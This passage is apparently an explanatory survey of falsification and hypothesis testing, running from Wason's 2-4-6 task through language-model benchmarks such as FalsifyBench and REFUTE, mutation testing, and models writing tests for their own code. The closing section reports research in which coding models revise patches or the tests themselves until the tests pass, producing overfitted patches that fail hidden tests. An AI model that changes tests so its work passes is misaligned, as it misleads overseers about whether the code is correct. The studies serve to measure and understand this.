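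In the table, the hypothesis is always "increases by two". Klayman and Ha use the same true rules, except for "decreasing numbers", which the starting set 2, 4, 6 would rule out.

| Relation | Example of the true rule | Positive test that refutes H | Negative test that refutes H |
|---|---|---|---|
| H is narrower than R | Increasing numbers | None exists | 2, 4, 7 (fits) |
| H is broader than R | Consecutive even numbers | 1, 3, 5 (does not fit) | None exists |
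| H and R partly overlap | Three even numbers | 1, 3, 5 (does not fit) | 4, 6, 2 (fits) |
| H and R do not overlap | Decreasing numbers | 6, 8, 10 (does not fit) | 6, 4, 2 (fits) |
| H and R are the same | Increases by two | None exists | None exists |

In Wason's game (the first row), a positive test gets the answer "yes" whether the hypothesis or the broader rule is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and no number of such tests can distinguish the two. In the second row, testing outside the hypothesis would be just as useless. Klayman and Ha therefore distinguish testing cases that the hypothesis says will not fit from testing the cases most likely to prove it wrong. People call both "seeking disconfirmation", and Popper recommended the second.

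A player does not know which row applies, but can sometimes estimate which kind of test is more likely to refute. Suppose the hypothesis and the true rule each cover the same share t of all cases. Then the number of cases wrongly inside H equals the number wrongly outside it. The first group is spread over a share t of all cases and the second over 1 − t, so

(chance that a positive test refutes) / (chance that a negative test refutes) = (1 − t) / t.

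Klayman and Ha use the example of an astronomer who wants to know which stars have planets. Suppose that 100 stars in 1,000 have them, and that the hypothesis picks out 100 stars, of which 60 do. Checking a star that the hypothesis picks out has a 40% chance of refuting it. Checking one of the other 900 has only a 4.4% chance, because just 40 of them have planets. Positive tests are therefore usually the better choice for rare phenomena, provided that the hypothesis covers about as many cases as the phenomenon does. This condition fails in Wason's game, where the hypothesis covers far too few cases.

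An overly narrow hypothesis is false only if it rules out the cases it misses. In the game, "increases by two" is wrong because the player has to state exactly which sets fit. The hypothesis that VAV1 regulates interleukin-2 allows for other regulators, so discovering one would not refute it. Negative tests matter for scientific claims that set a boundary, such as the claim that a drug helps only patients with a certain mutation. A tester that gives the drug only to those patients cannot discover that it also helps others.

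### FalsifyBench

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers in Wason's 2-4-6 task with words, partly because the original task is very probably in language models' training data. The player sees three items, such as a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsier, and has to work out which category the rule describes. The rule is always a broad category, here "animal", but the items come from a narrower category within it, here "vertebrate". A player that starts with "vertebrates" can name fish and frogs for the whole game without learning that the rule is broader. To find that out, it has to try invertebrates, such as a beetle, a spider and a snail.

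On each turn, the player either states its hypothesis and proposes three items, or guesses the rule. The game lasts up to 20 turns, and a wrong guess does not end it. The same model, called separately, acts as the oracle and judges the items and guesses. The researchers generated 17,905 games from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and chose 100 of them with reasonably familiar words.

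Of the 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat solved the most games (75%), followed by GPT-OSS-120B at 68%. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the instruction-tuned models, which answer without reasoning at length first, and solved 41%. GPT-5-Nano, one of the smallest models, solved only 12% even with reasoning. These results date from early 2026, and stronger models have come out since, so they are not an upper limit.

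Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the instruction-tuned models. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the share of positive tests and the success rate was −0.779. Twelve models is a small sample, and stronger models may be better both at choosing tests and at solving games, so Bertolazzi and colleagues also analysed the 1,200 individual games with a statistical model that allows for differences between the language models. They estimate that the odds of solving a game are about a third lower when the share of positive tests is ten percentage points higher, while the oracle's mistakes made no clear difference. This correlation may still not be causal, because a player may test outside its hypothesis more often in games where the broader category comes easily to mind, and those games are easier to solve anyway.

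The researchers then had GPT-5-Mini label how each hypothesis related to the true rule. For nearly every model, the hypothesis was too narrow on more than half of the test turns, as the design intended. The labels also show that tests refuted the hypothesis on 59% of GPT-OSS-20B's turns and 18% of Llama-4-Maverick's. A player that refutes its hypothesis still has to think of a better one, and GPT-5.2-Chat solved more games than GPT-OSS-20B despite a lower refutation rate of 49.5%.

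The failed games point to the same difficulty. The share of turns on which GPT-5.2-Chat's hypothesis partly overlapped with the rule was 27 percentage points higher in failed games than in solved ones, and the gap was more than 20 points for GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5. When a hypothesis and the rule partly overlap, positive and negative tests can both refute the hypothesis, so the choice between them matters less. The models had instead stopped moving from narrow to broad categories, often to guess rules about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". At least one such hypothesis appeared in 92% of GPT-5.2-Chat's failed games and 98% of GLM-5's. This is probably partly because failed games run to the turn limit, which gives a player more chances to try a strange idea. The weakest models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, showed no significant difference between failed and solved games.

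### Prompts and training that encourage disconfirming tests

Bertolazzi and colleagues only observed how models play. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) also tried to change how models play. They kept Wason's three-number format but varied the rules. One game starts with −9, 55, −71, which fits four rules: all three numbers are odd, the middle one is the largest, the signs are mixed, and at least one is a multiple of 3. Each is the hidden rule in a different game. The model alternates between guessing the rule and testing a set for 45 rounds, and the researchers count the game as solved if any guess was right. This is generous, because a model can guess the rule and then abandon it.

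Their measure of bias, which is close to Wason's, is the number of tests incompatible with the model's current guess divided by the number compatible with it, counted up to the first correct guess. A ratio of 0.25 means one negative test for every four positive ones. Without any special prompt, all eleven models had a ratio below 1, from 0.14 to 0.72. The eleven include three sizes of Qwen3 counted twice, once with "thinking" mode on and once with it off. Models with higher ratios tended to solve more games.

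The researchers then borrowed two instructions that had helped people. Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick one property of the last set it tested and build a set with the opposite property. For example, it might follow a rising set with a falling one. Dual-Goal labels sets that fit the hidden rule DAX and all others MED, and asks the model to describe the rule for each. In an earlier experiment, Dual-Goal helped people although they used even fewer negative tests than usual. According to Klayman and Ha, people treated MED as a hypothesis of its own and tested it with positive examples, which were also negative tests of DAX.

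The table gives simple averages of the published figures for the six models with thinking and the five without. The ratio is the number of incompatible tests divided by the number of compatible tests.

| Prompt | Success, thinking | Ratio, thinking | Success, no thinking | Ratio, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42% | 0.30 | 19% | 0.44 |
| Think-in-Opposites | 55% | 0.46 | 25% | 0.50 |
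| Dual-Goal | 57% | 0.65 | 13% | 0.46 |

Jhaveri and colleagues report that the prompts raised success from 42% to 56% on average. The table shows this gain for the thinking models when the two prompts are averaged. Without thinking, Think-in-Opposites raised success slightly, while Dual-Goal lowered it.

Because the researchers chose the prompts, this result is better evidence than a correlation would be that how a model tests affects whether it finds the rule. But the share of disconfirming tests cannot be the whole explanation. Turning on thinking raised the success of all three Qwen3 models. The largest went from 33% to 41%, while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Think-in-Opposites raised QwQ-32B's success from 50% to 59% but barely changed its ratio. Perhaps thinking models get more out of each answer, or choose more informative tests of either kind. The ratio would not reflect that,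 since it does not distinguish a careful negative test from a pointless one.

The researchers then tried to make the habit permanent by fine-tuning Qwen3 models on tests that a model had produced under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, with the prompt itself removed. On new number rules, a model trained on its own prompted tests did about as well without the prompt as it had with it. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on prompted tests from the 32-billion-parameter model nearly tripled the smaller model's success.

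The training also carried over to the Blicket test, a game from developmental psychology in which the player has to find out which objects switch on a machine and by what rule. The trained models beat the untrained ones, though adapting the prompt to the new game helped more than the training did. In mathematics, the researchers told a model when its answer was wrong and let it retry up to five times. The smaller trained model eventually solved 60% of the problems from the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, compared with 33% for the untrained one. The larger model's gain was not statistically significant. Because the researchers provided the refutation, the mathematics experiment measures how well a model gives up a wrong answer and is only weak evidence of whether it can design a test. The comparison model also had no extra training of any kind, so it is unclear how much of the gain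 came from learning to think in opposites.

### Simulations in which falsification misleads

These games reward players who try to refute their own hypotheses. But in simulations by Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, in *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, agents who tried to falsify their theories did not end up with better ones. Before running the simulations, all three researchers had expected that they would.

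In their preprint, the world is a set of artificial data with 20 or 100 dimensions, grouped into clusters. The dimensions could be, for example, the height, weight and memory of an alien species. To run an experiment, an agent fixes one dimension at a chosen value and observes the others. Its theory is an autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses each observation into three or six numbers and then reconstructs the original from them. A theory is better if its reconstructions are more accurate. Groups of five or ten agents collect 300 observations in total and share data or theories as they go.

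The groups differ in how they choose experiments. A falsifying agent usually runs its next experiment close to an earlier observation that its theory reconstructs badly, while a confirming agent stays close to observations that its theory reconstructs well. Agents in the "disagreement" group experiment where two theories make different predictions, and those in the "novelty" group experiment as far as possible from anything seen before. A random agent ignores its theory. The researchers scored each theory twice, on the data that the agents had collected and on a held-out test of 10,000 fresh samples from the whole world. The table shows how much each group's error differed from that of random choice, averaged over about 9,000 simulations, so a positive number is worse than random.

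| How agents choose experiments | Error on their own data | Error on the whole world |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | −433 | +1,228 |
| Disagreement | −405 | +667 |
| Falsification | −276 | +657 |
| Novelty | +158 | +262 |

Falsification was much less harmful than confirmation, but agents using either strategy would have thought they were doing better than the random agents when they were doing worse. Dubova and colleagues call this an "illusion of epistemic success". The agents kept returning to a narrow part of the world that was easy to describe. Starting each agent with up to 100 random observations did not change the ranking.

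How far this applies to a tester depends on how falsification is defined in the model. Its agents return to places where the theory has already done badly, whereas Popper wanted scientists to derive a risky prediction about something new. The agents also never drop a theory after a failed prediction, because the network only adjusts a little. The score weights every part of the world equally, so an agent that understood one region very well would get little credit, a limitation that Dubova and colleagues acknowledge.

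Random tests also work badly when the hypothesis is wrong about only a few cases. In Wason's game with numbers from −99 to 100 and the hypothesis "increases by two", about one random set in six refutes the hypothesis if the true rule is "increasing numbers". Only about one in 82,000 does if the true rule is "consecutive even numbers", because the set has to increase by two and consist of odd numbers. In the second case, a positive test would refute the hypothesis half the time.

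In both the simulations and the games, tests chosen from too narrow a range of cases make a theory look better than it is. In Wason's game, that range is the cases that fit the player's hypothesis, and a negative test tries a case outside it. In the simulations, however, falsification is one of the strategies that keep agents within a narrow range.

In *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, Jessica Hullman (2022) finds the worry plausible because some design principles in her own field, data visualisation, rest on a narrow class of experiments. Her main objection is that to choose experiments at random, a scientist must first define the space of possible experiments, which already takes a theory of what matters. She suggests defining that space explicitly and sampling it more evenly, without giving up theory. A commenter named Sandro adds a case from economics, where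 two camps disagreed about whether the Nash equilibrium, a standard prediction of game theory, describes how people play. Each camp tested it on the kind of game that suited its own view and found what it expected. Dubova replied in the same discussion that perfectly theory-free experiments are probably unachievable, but asked whether perfect falsification is any more achievable.

Musslick, Hewson and colleagues, including Dubova, repeated the comparison with more realistic worlds in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research* (2023). They generated the data with four established models of human cognition and used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, as the theory. Falsification here meant predicting where the theory's error would be largest and experimenting there. It worked better than choosing experiments at random for decisions between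 gambles, but worse in the other three domains. Musslick and colleagues attributed the worse results to narrow sampling. That can't be the full explanation, because in the gambling task the observations from falsification also varied far less than the random ones, yet they produced a better theory.

The original study appeared in the journal *Collective Intelligence* in February 2026. In *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), a Santa Fe Institute news release about the study, Dubova cautions that it is too early for scientists to replace designed experiments with random ones.

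### When someone else chooses the tests

In FalsifyBench and in the experiments of Jhaveri and colleagues, the model that proposes the hypothesis also chooses the tests. Neither study measures what happens when another agent chooses them. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), students consistently tried to disconfirm hypotheses when they only had to assess them, but followed a different strategy in the 2-4-6 task, where they also had to come up with the hypotheses. This suggests that giving the two jobs to different agents might help, though the tasks differed in other ways and language models may not behave like students.

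A separate tester does not know the true rule either, so it still has to choose between testing sets that fit the hypothesis and sets that don't. Telling it to refute the hypothesis does not tell it which to choose. If the hypothesis is "increases by two" and the true rule is broader, the tester will never find a set that increases by two and breaks the rule, however hard it searches. If the tester is a copy of the proposer, it may also fail to think of the same broader categories. Even with good tests, the proposer still has to come up with the next hypothesis, and the better models in FalsifyBench often went wrong at that step.

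Musslick and colleagues used separate programs for theory and experiment, but the program that chose experiments used only the theory and the data already collected. A tester built from a language model could also draw on its own knowledge. Researchers could measure how useful such a tester is by giving the same hypotheses from the recorded FalsifyBench games to the model that proposed them, a fresh copy of it and a different model, then counting how often each one's next test refutes them. Separating the proposer from the tester is easier with computer programs, because a model can look for an input that breaks code it did not write.

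## REFUTE and its successors: finding counterexamples to wrong programs

A program written to solve a problem amounts to the hypothesis that its output will be right for every valid input, and a single wrong output refutes that hypothesis.

A program that has to pay an amount of money with as few coins as possible might always take the largest coin that still fits. This works for every amount when the coins are worth 1, 5 and 10. Paying 6 with coins worth 1, 3 and 4 is a counterexample, because the program pays 4 + 1 + 1 when two 3s would do.

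A counterexample to a program must be an input that the problem allows. If the problem guarantees a coin worth 1, a set of coins worth only 3 and 4 does not show that the program is wrong, even if the program crashes on it. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel et al., 2025) therefore divides a claim into conditions and a proposition that should hold whenever the conditions do. Scientific hypotheses have conditions too. For example, water that boils at 95°C on a mountain does not refute a claim about its boiling point at sea level.

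### How REFUTE tests a model

In February 2025, Sinha and colleagues released REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 wrong programs from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. Competitors there can "hack" each other's programs by submitting an input that makes them fail.

The researchers started with 647 recent problems. They dropped the easiest ones and those with several right outputs or an interactive grader, which left 403. For each remaining problem they picked one wrong program, preferring those that had passed all the organisers' tests before someone hacked them, then those that had passed many tests before failing one. A language model then wrote a random input generator for each problem without seeing the wrong program, and the researchers discarded the 58 programs that these inputs broke within a minute. They removed another 21 whose authors had deliberately inserted an error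 that only one unlikely number would trigger, perhaps as bait for hackers.

The model under test receives the problem and the wrong program. It must write a second program that prints an input, which lets it produce inputs too long to write out by hand. A validator checks that the input obeys the problem's constraints. The wrong program and a correct one, which the model normally cannot see, then both run on the input. If their outputs differ, the model has found a counterexample.

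OpenAI's o3-mini (high) found a counterexample for about 9% of the wrong programs, although its contest rating implied that it could solve about 49% of the problems. DeepSeek-R1 could solve an estimated 44% of the problems but found counterexamples for at most 8.6% of the programs in the main tests. Letting the models run code helped R1 but not o3-mini.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Sinha and colleagues estimated the solving rates from ratings instead of having the models solve these problems. They also selected programs that were hard to break, but did not similarly select problems that were hard to solve. Even so, 9% is a very low success rate for a tester. If correct programs always survive testing and 91% of wrong ones do too, survival has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 and raises a 20% prior probability that a program is correct to less than 22%.

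### Why checking was harder than solving

Someone refuting a program has to follow another person's method, find the mistaken assumption in it and build a valid input on which that assumption fails, while someone solving the problem can use any method they know. In the coin problem, a solver can use a standard method that compares all the options, but a tester has to realise that taking the largest coin can lead to a wrong answer, then find a set of coins for which it does.

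This also helps explain why access to a correct solution hardly helped. When Sinha and colleagues added one to the prompt, o3-mini's success rate rose only from 8.6% to 9.3%, while R1's fell from 5.8% to 4.6%. A correct program gives the right output for every input, but reading it does not show which input makes the wrong program fail. The models had to find that input by reasoning alone, because they could not run code in this version of the test.

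In another experiment, the models wrote a random input generator and a simple, slow solution to the problem, then searched for an input on which the slow solution and the wrong program disagreed. DeepSeek-V3 found counterexamples for 4.0% of the programs this way, and for 15.1% when the search used the correct program instead of the model's own slow solution. Across the models, about 30% of searches ended with a false counterexample because the slow solution was wrong. Much of the difficulty was therefore in the oracle, the program that supplies the expected output, because a tester with the wrong expected output will "refute" a correct program.

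### What models could do by 2026

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (October 2026) still cites REFUTE's figures of 48% and 9% as evidence that models solve problems better than they find counterexamples. Newer models do far better on similar tasks in other benchmarks, but those results do not measure progress on REFUTE itself.

*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that attacks programs that passed one test suite but failed a stricter official one. The agent found inputs that broke 65% of these programs when its model, DeepSeek V3.2, reasoned at length before answering, and 24% when it did not.

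*Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces UOJ-Bench, the closest successor to REFUTE, built from a Chinese programming site. Its Hard set contains programs that passed every standard test before another user found a counterexample. Xu and colleagues count only 42 such programs in REFUTE. In their June tests, no model found counterexamples to more than half of the Hard set in one attempt. Many attempts raised success above 90%, but they considered the cost impractical for large-scale use.

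By October, *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) had reported that GPT-5.5 found counterexamples to 77% of the programs in the same Hard set in one attempt without tools, and Claude Opus 4.8 to 67%. The models weren't told that the programs were wrong, so they could also accept them as correct. Opus accepted about a quarter of them. When it submitted a counterexample, it was right 89% of the time, so most of its failures came from not noticing a fault.

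GPT-5.5 failed to find counterexamples to 23% of the wrong programs, so a program's survival has a likelihood ratio of about 4.3 and would raise a 20% prior probability that it is correct to 52%. The site publishes its users' counterexamples, so some may have been in the models' training data. However, GPT-5.5 found counterexamples to 92% of the wrong programs for the harder problems in Deng and colleagues' second benchmark, which uses contests from 2026. The official tests had already caught all of those programs, so their faults may have been easier to find.

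The second benchmark also includes correct programs. On the harder problems, GPT-5.5 judged about one in five of these correct programs to be wrong. Requiring a counterexample removes these false alarms if the validator and the reference program are sound, because a correct program then has no counterexample. This check isn't available in fields where a tester can only give its opinion of a hypothesis.

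A working counterexample does not show that the tester understands the fault. Three competitive programmers checked 400 explanations from a smaller model that Deng and colleagues trained for the task. Of the wrong or empty explanations, 10% still came with an input that broke the program.

### Testing programs the agent has not seen

A tester can also write one test suite for a problem and run it on every program meant to solve that problem. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (August 2026), Xie, Xie and colleagues gave coding agents a problem and one correct solution, but none of the programs to be tested. A suite written this way cannot overfit to those programs, and it also works as a held-out test if the proposer never sees it.

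On 41 recent Codeforces problems, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 wrote up to 50 test inputs per problem. These inputs caught 95.2% of 63 wrong programs, while the strongest comparison method, CodeContests+, caught 80.9%. With so few programs, the difference is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 33 percentage points.

This does not mean that models went from 9% to 95%. The table shows how the tasks differ.

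| | REFUTE | UOJ-Bench, Hard | Auditor study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester sees the wrong program | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tester sees a correct program | In some versions | No | Yes |
| Inputs that count | 1 | 1 | Up to 50 |
| Author of the wrong programs | Contest entrants | Users of the site | Language models |
| Evidence that they are wrong | Official tests or a hack | A hack | At least one compared method caught them |
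| Result | 9% | 77% | 95.2% |

Xie and colleagues included a wrong program in their pool only if at least one of the methods they compared caught it. The agent's published catch rate of 95.2% can therefore rank it against the other methods, but it doesn't estimate how many wrong programs get through. If another 30 wrong programs had escaped every method, the published rate would be the same, but the agent would have caught only about 64% of all the wrong programs. Their selection rule leaves out the programs that are hardest to catch, while REFUTE's filter removes those that random inputs break easily. In the auditor study, random inputs caught 45% of the pool, and a single input chosen at random from the agent's suite caught 22%.

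The agent seems to succeed partly because it can run code and revise its tests. In a separate comparison using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an agent caught 90% of the wrong programs, while the same model caught 67% when it wrote its tests in one go.

Xie and colleagues also had five agents test 20,375 programs that the Japanese contest site AtCoder had accepted as correct. Together, the agents showed that at least 906 were wrong. Their test suites were still no better overall than AtCoder's official ones, since each agent's suites caught slightly fewer errors on programs that AtCoder had rejected.

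To arrive at 906, the researchers dropped another 1,094 accused programs because every input that seemed to break them violated the problem's constraints. The oracle, a vote among eight accepted solutions, could also be wrong. On one problem it disagreed with most of a larger sample of accepted programs, and the researchers withdrew 123 accusations made by one of the agents. On another, a newly written reference program was based on the same misreading of the problem as the faulty programs, and a brute-force check exposed the mistake.

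### Mutation testing

These studies grade a tester on errors that programmers or models made unintentionally. Mutation testing instead plants errors on purpose by making small changes to a program. Each changed version is called a "mutant", and the test suite is run on every mutant. A test "kills" a mutant if it fails on the mutant but passes on the original. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills.

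This is stricter than counting the lines of code that tests run. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, give the example of a function that should return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original unchanged. A test can run every line and confirm that the result is in order without checking whether the original list changed.

A perfect mutation score can still be misleading. Suppose a suite for the coin program has two tests, both with coins worth 1, 5 and 10. The program should return one coin for an amount of 10 and two for 20. Someone then plants four errors in the program.

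| Planted error | Coins for 10 (should be 1) | Coins for 20 (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a coin only if it is worth less than the amount left | 5 | 6 |
| Starts with the smallest coin | 10 | 20 |
| Starts counting at 1 instead of 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Uses each kind of coin at most once | 1 | 3 |

The first test kills three mutants and the second kills all four, so the suite scores 100%. The unaltered program passes both tests, yet it is wrong for coins worth 1, 3 and 4. More tests with coins worth 1, 5 and 10 would never reveal this, because taking the largest coin always works for that set. Killing the mutants shows only that the tests catch slips in carrying out this method, but the program is wrong because of the method itself.

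Mutation testing relies on two assumptions to generalize from planted errors to real ones. One is that competent programmers write nearly correct programs. The other, known as the coupling effect, is that tests sensitive enough to catch simple errors will catch most complex ones. The coin program violates the first assumption, and the suite shows that the second can fail.

A better choice of planted errors would have helped. Someone could take a correct program that compares all the coins and change one line so that it always takes the largest. The two tests would not catch this error, which would show the tester what kind of test was missing.

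### AdverTest: one agent plants errors, another catches them

In *Test vs Mutant*, Chang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had a language model look for such errors. In their system, AdverTest, one agent writes tests for a program while another plants single-line errors in it, producing faulty versions called mutants. The system runs the tests and gives the test agent a description of every mutant they missed, so that the agent can write tests to catch those mutants. The mutant agent then plants new errors on lines where earlier ones went undetected or that no test reaches. The two agents take turns for a fixed number of rounds, and the test agent goes last.

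AdverTest's test suites detected 66.6% of 200 real bugs from open-source Java projects. The best earlier system based on a language model, HITS, detected 61.4%. EvoSuite, an older search-based tool, detected 44.4%, even though its tests covered the most code.

The researchers then removed parts of the system and measured the effect on 50 of the bugs.

| Version | Bugs detected |
|---|---|
| Full system | 54% |
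| Conventional rule-based tool plants the errors | 46% |
| Test agent learns only which lines its tests miss | 34% |
| No rounds after the first set of tests | 26% |

The loop clearly helped. The advantage over rule-based mutants is only four bugs, so it is much less certain.

One of the bugs was in a charting library that arranges blocks inside a container. The program crashed if the left block was wider than the container, and the first tests didn't cover that case. The mutant agent then replaced a call to `Math.max` with `Math.min`. The tests still passed, so the test agent wrote one with a container narrower than the block, which exposed the bug.

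However, both agents worked from the repaired program, and the mutant was made by altering that repair. Chang and colleagues generated all tests from repaired versions and used the buggy ones only for scoring. They argue that a tool given the buggy version would treat its behaviour as correct, and they acknowledge that the repair can provide hints. The 66.6% therefore measures how well the tests detect departures from a program already known to be right, whereas a tester in science has no repaired version of the hypothesis to work from.

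The mutant agent can also overlook parts of a program. When Chang and colleagues adapted AdverTest to Python, it found 7 of 12 bugs. Many of the buggy lines had no mutants because the agent had concentrated on other lines. After the researchers told the agent to target the neglected lines, the system found 11. They made this change after noticing the problem during the Python work, so the second figure may be optimistic.

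### Planted errors in scientific hypotheses

In mathematics, researchers can plant an error by removing a condition from a theorem. For example, every continuous function on a closed, bounded interval is bounded. This is false without the word "closed", because 1/x is continuous but unbounded on the open interval between 0 and 1. According to *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, *Learning to Disprove* (2026) used this method to make about 575,000 altered theorems for training models.

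Suppose experiments have confirmed that VAV1 regulates interleukin-2 in one type of immune cell. A researcher could plant errors in this claim by reversing the direction of the effect, extending it to all immune cells, or replacing VAV1 with a gene that is active in the same cells but had no effect in the laboratory. The researcher could also plant errors in the analysis, for example by swapping the labels of treated and untreated samples. A good tester would reject the altered versions and pass the original. The exam has to include the original, because a tester that rejects everything would catch every planted error.

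The planted errors need to vary too. POPPER's shuffled data contained claims with no underlying relationship but no confounded claims, so a good score on it can be as misleading as the coin suite's 100%.

Planted errors in science are also harder to label. About 3% of AdverTest's mutants behaved exactly like the original program, so no test could detect them. Similarly, the substitute gene might be a real regulator that the laboratory missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by using simulated data, where they decide what is true, but the data contain only the confounders they thought to include.

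## One model writing both the code and its tests

In most of the software studies so far, the tester attacked programs that someone else had written. But coding agents usually write the tests for their own programs. Each test pairs an input with the output the agent expects, so the agent also acts as the oracle. If it misunderstands the task, it can write a wrong program and then tests that expect the wrong output.

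A separate tester helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake as the model that wrote the code. An experiment in the 1980s measured how often human programmers working separately made the same mistakes.

### Programmers who made the same mistakes independently

Some safety-critical systems run several programs that separate teams wrote from one specification, and use the majority output. This method, called N-version programming, relies on the programs failing independently, so that two rarely fail on the same input. Some engineers also proposed testing two such programs against each other and accepting every output on which they agreed, which would save the work of working out the correct outputs.

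*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption on 27 programs written by students at two American universities. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students wrote their programs separately, using the same specification and 15 worked examples, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

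Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, each program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. One of these programs failed on 231 inputs, including all 37 on which another failed.

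The shared faults all involved programs from both universities, so local teaching does not explain them. Knight and Leveson also doubted that the specification caused them, because they had corrected it after an earlier experiment. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same mistake. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

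Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 initial tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

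The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has radius 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them. A tester that made the same mistake when working out the expected outputs would approve all of these programs.

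Using a different coding agent helped only a little. When two programs each failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs 65% of the time if the same agent wrote both, and 55% of the time if different agents did.

Ron and colleagues also tried every group of three programs and found that majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one bad program with 10,469 failures inflated the 387 average, and the other 47 programs averaged about 173. Voting was therefore good at removing one program's unusual mistakes but did much less about mistakes that many programs shared.

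### Tests written after the faulty code

When one model writes both the program and the tests, it can also copy a mistake from one to the other. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measures the size of this effect.

The researchers used Python tasks from three benchmarks: HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, which has longer tasks that often require external libraries. Five models (Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini) wrote ten programs for each task. The researchers kept only programs that ran without crashing but gave a wrong output. They dropped any program that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, then kept the one that failed the fewest for each task, so the remaining faults were hard to find.

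The models then wrote tests for these programs. When a model started a new session and saw only the task description, its tests detected about 25% of the faults. When it wrote the tests in the same session as the faulty program, those tests detected about 14%. The table shows how much detection fell, on average, when the model had access to the faulty code.

| How the model wrote the tests | Change from description alone (percentage points) |
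|---|---|
| In the same session, after writing the code | −11.7 |
| In a new session, from the description and the code | −13.2 |
| In a new session, from the code alone | −15.1 |
| After summarising the code | −15.5 |
| After reasoning step by step | −13.4 |
| After questioning and revising its first tests | −13.4 |

The effect appeared in all five models. For tests from the same session, the fall ranged from 7.9 points for Llama to 17.7 for GPT-4.1-mini. Once a model could see the code, removing the task description lowered results by only another 1.9 points, which suggests that it was relying mainly on the code. Even a deliberately vague description without the code worked better than the full description with it. On MBPP, the difference was between 10.6 and 14 points, depending on how the researchers had weakened the description.

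Tests written from the description alone still missed three-quarters of the faults. If correct programs always pass, passing these tests has a likelihood ratio of 1.33, which raises a 20% prior probability that a program is correct to 25%. For tests written in the same session as the code, the ratio is 1.16 and the probability rises to 22.5%. Both ratios would be higher if the faults were easier to detect, and larger models would probably detect more of these faults.

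### Triggering a fault without detecting it

Konstantinou and colleagues distinguish between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program produce a different output than a correct program would. It detects the fault if it also checks for the correct output, so the faulty program fails and a correct one passes.

The coin program from earlier, for example, pays 6 with three coins instead of two when the coins are worth 1, 3 and 4. Any test with this input triggers the fault. A test whose expected answer is two coins detects it, but if the expected answer is three, the faulty program passes and a correct one would fail.

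Models that saw only the task description often triggered fewer faults than models that saw the code, but they detected more. The models that saw the code apparently found inputs that triggered the faults but wrote the wrong expected outputs. This is an inference, because Konstantinou and colleagues did not check the expected outputs directly.

Too few tests or low code coverage would explain the results less well. Asking models to question and revise their tests produced the most tests but did not restore detection. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests this way, compared with 4,374 from the description alone. The tests also ran about 97% of the programs' lines on average, whether the model worked from the description alone or in the same session as the code.

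*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) provides more evidence that expected outputs are the hard part of writing tests. Its test suites included inputs known to trigger the faults, and the models had an explicit description of the correct behaviour, but the suites detected at most about 30% of the faults.

### Revising the code until it passes

A coding agent usually reruns its tests and changes the program until they pass, so the program can overfit to them.

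Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, using 449 real problems from open-source Python projects. For each one, a system wrote a patch, a code change meant to fix the problem. Another system used the same language model to write a test from the problem report and the old code. Neither system had access to the developers' own tests, which served as held-out tests.

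With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of the 229 patches that passed the generated test (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33%) did. Ahmed and colleagues count all these failures as overfitting, but nobody had yet revised the patches to pass the generated tests, which had failed to catch many wrong patches.

The researchers then let the model revise the 220 patches that had failed. It could see the test and the error messages, and could change either the patch or the test up to 15 times. Only 22 more patches passed, and 14 of those failed the hidden tests. In other versions of the experiment, the model learned only whether the patch had passed. The results below are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

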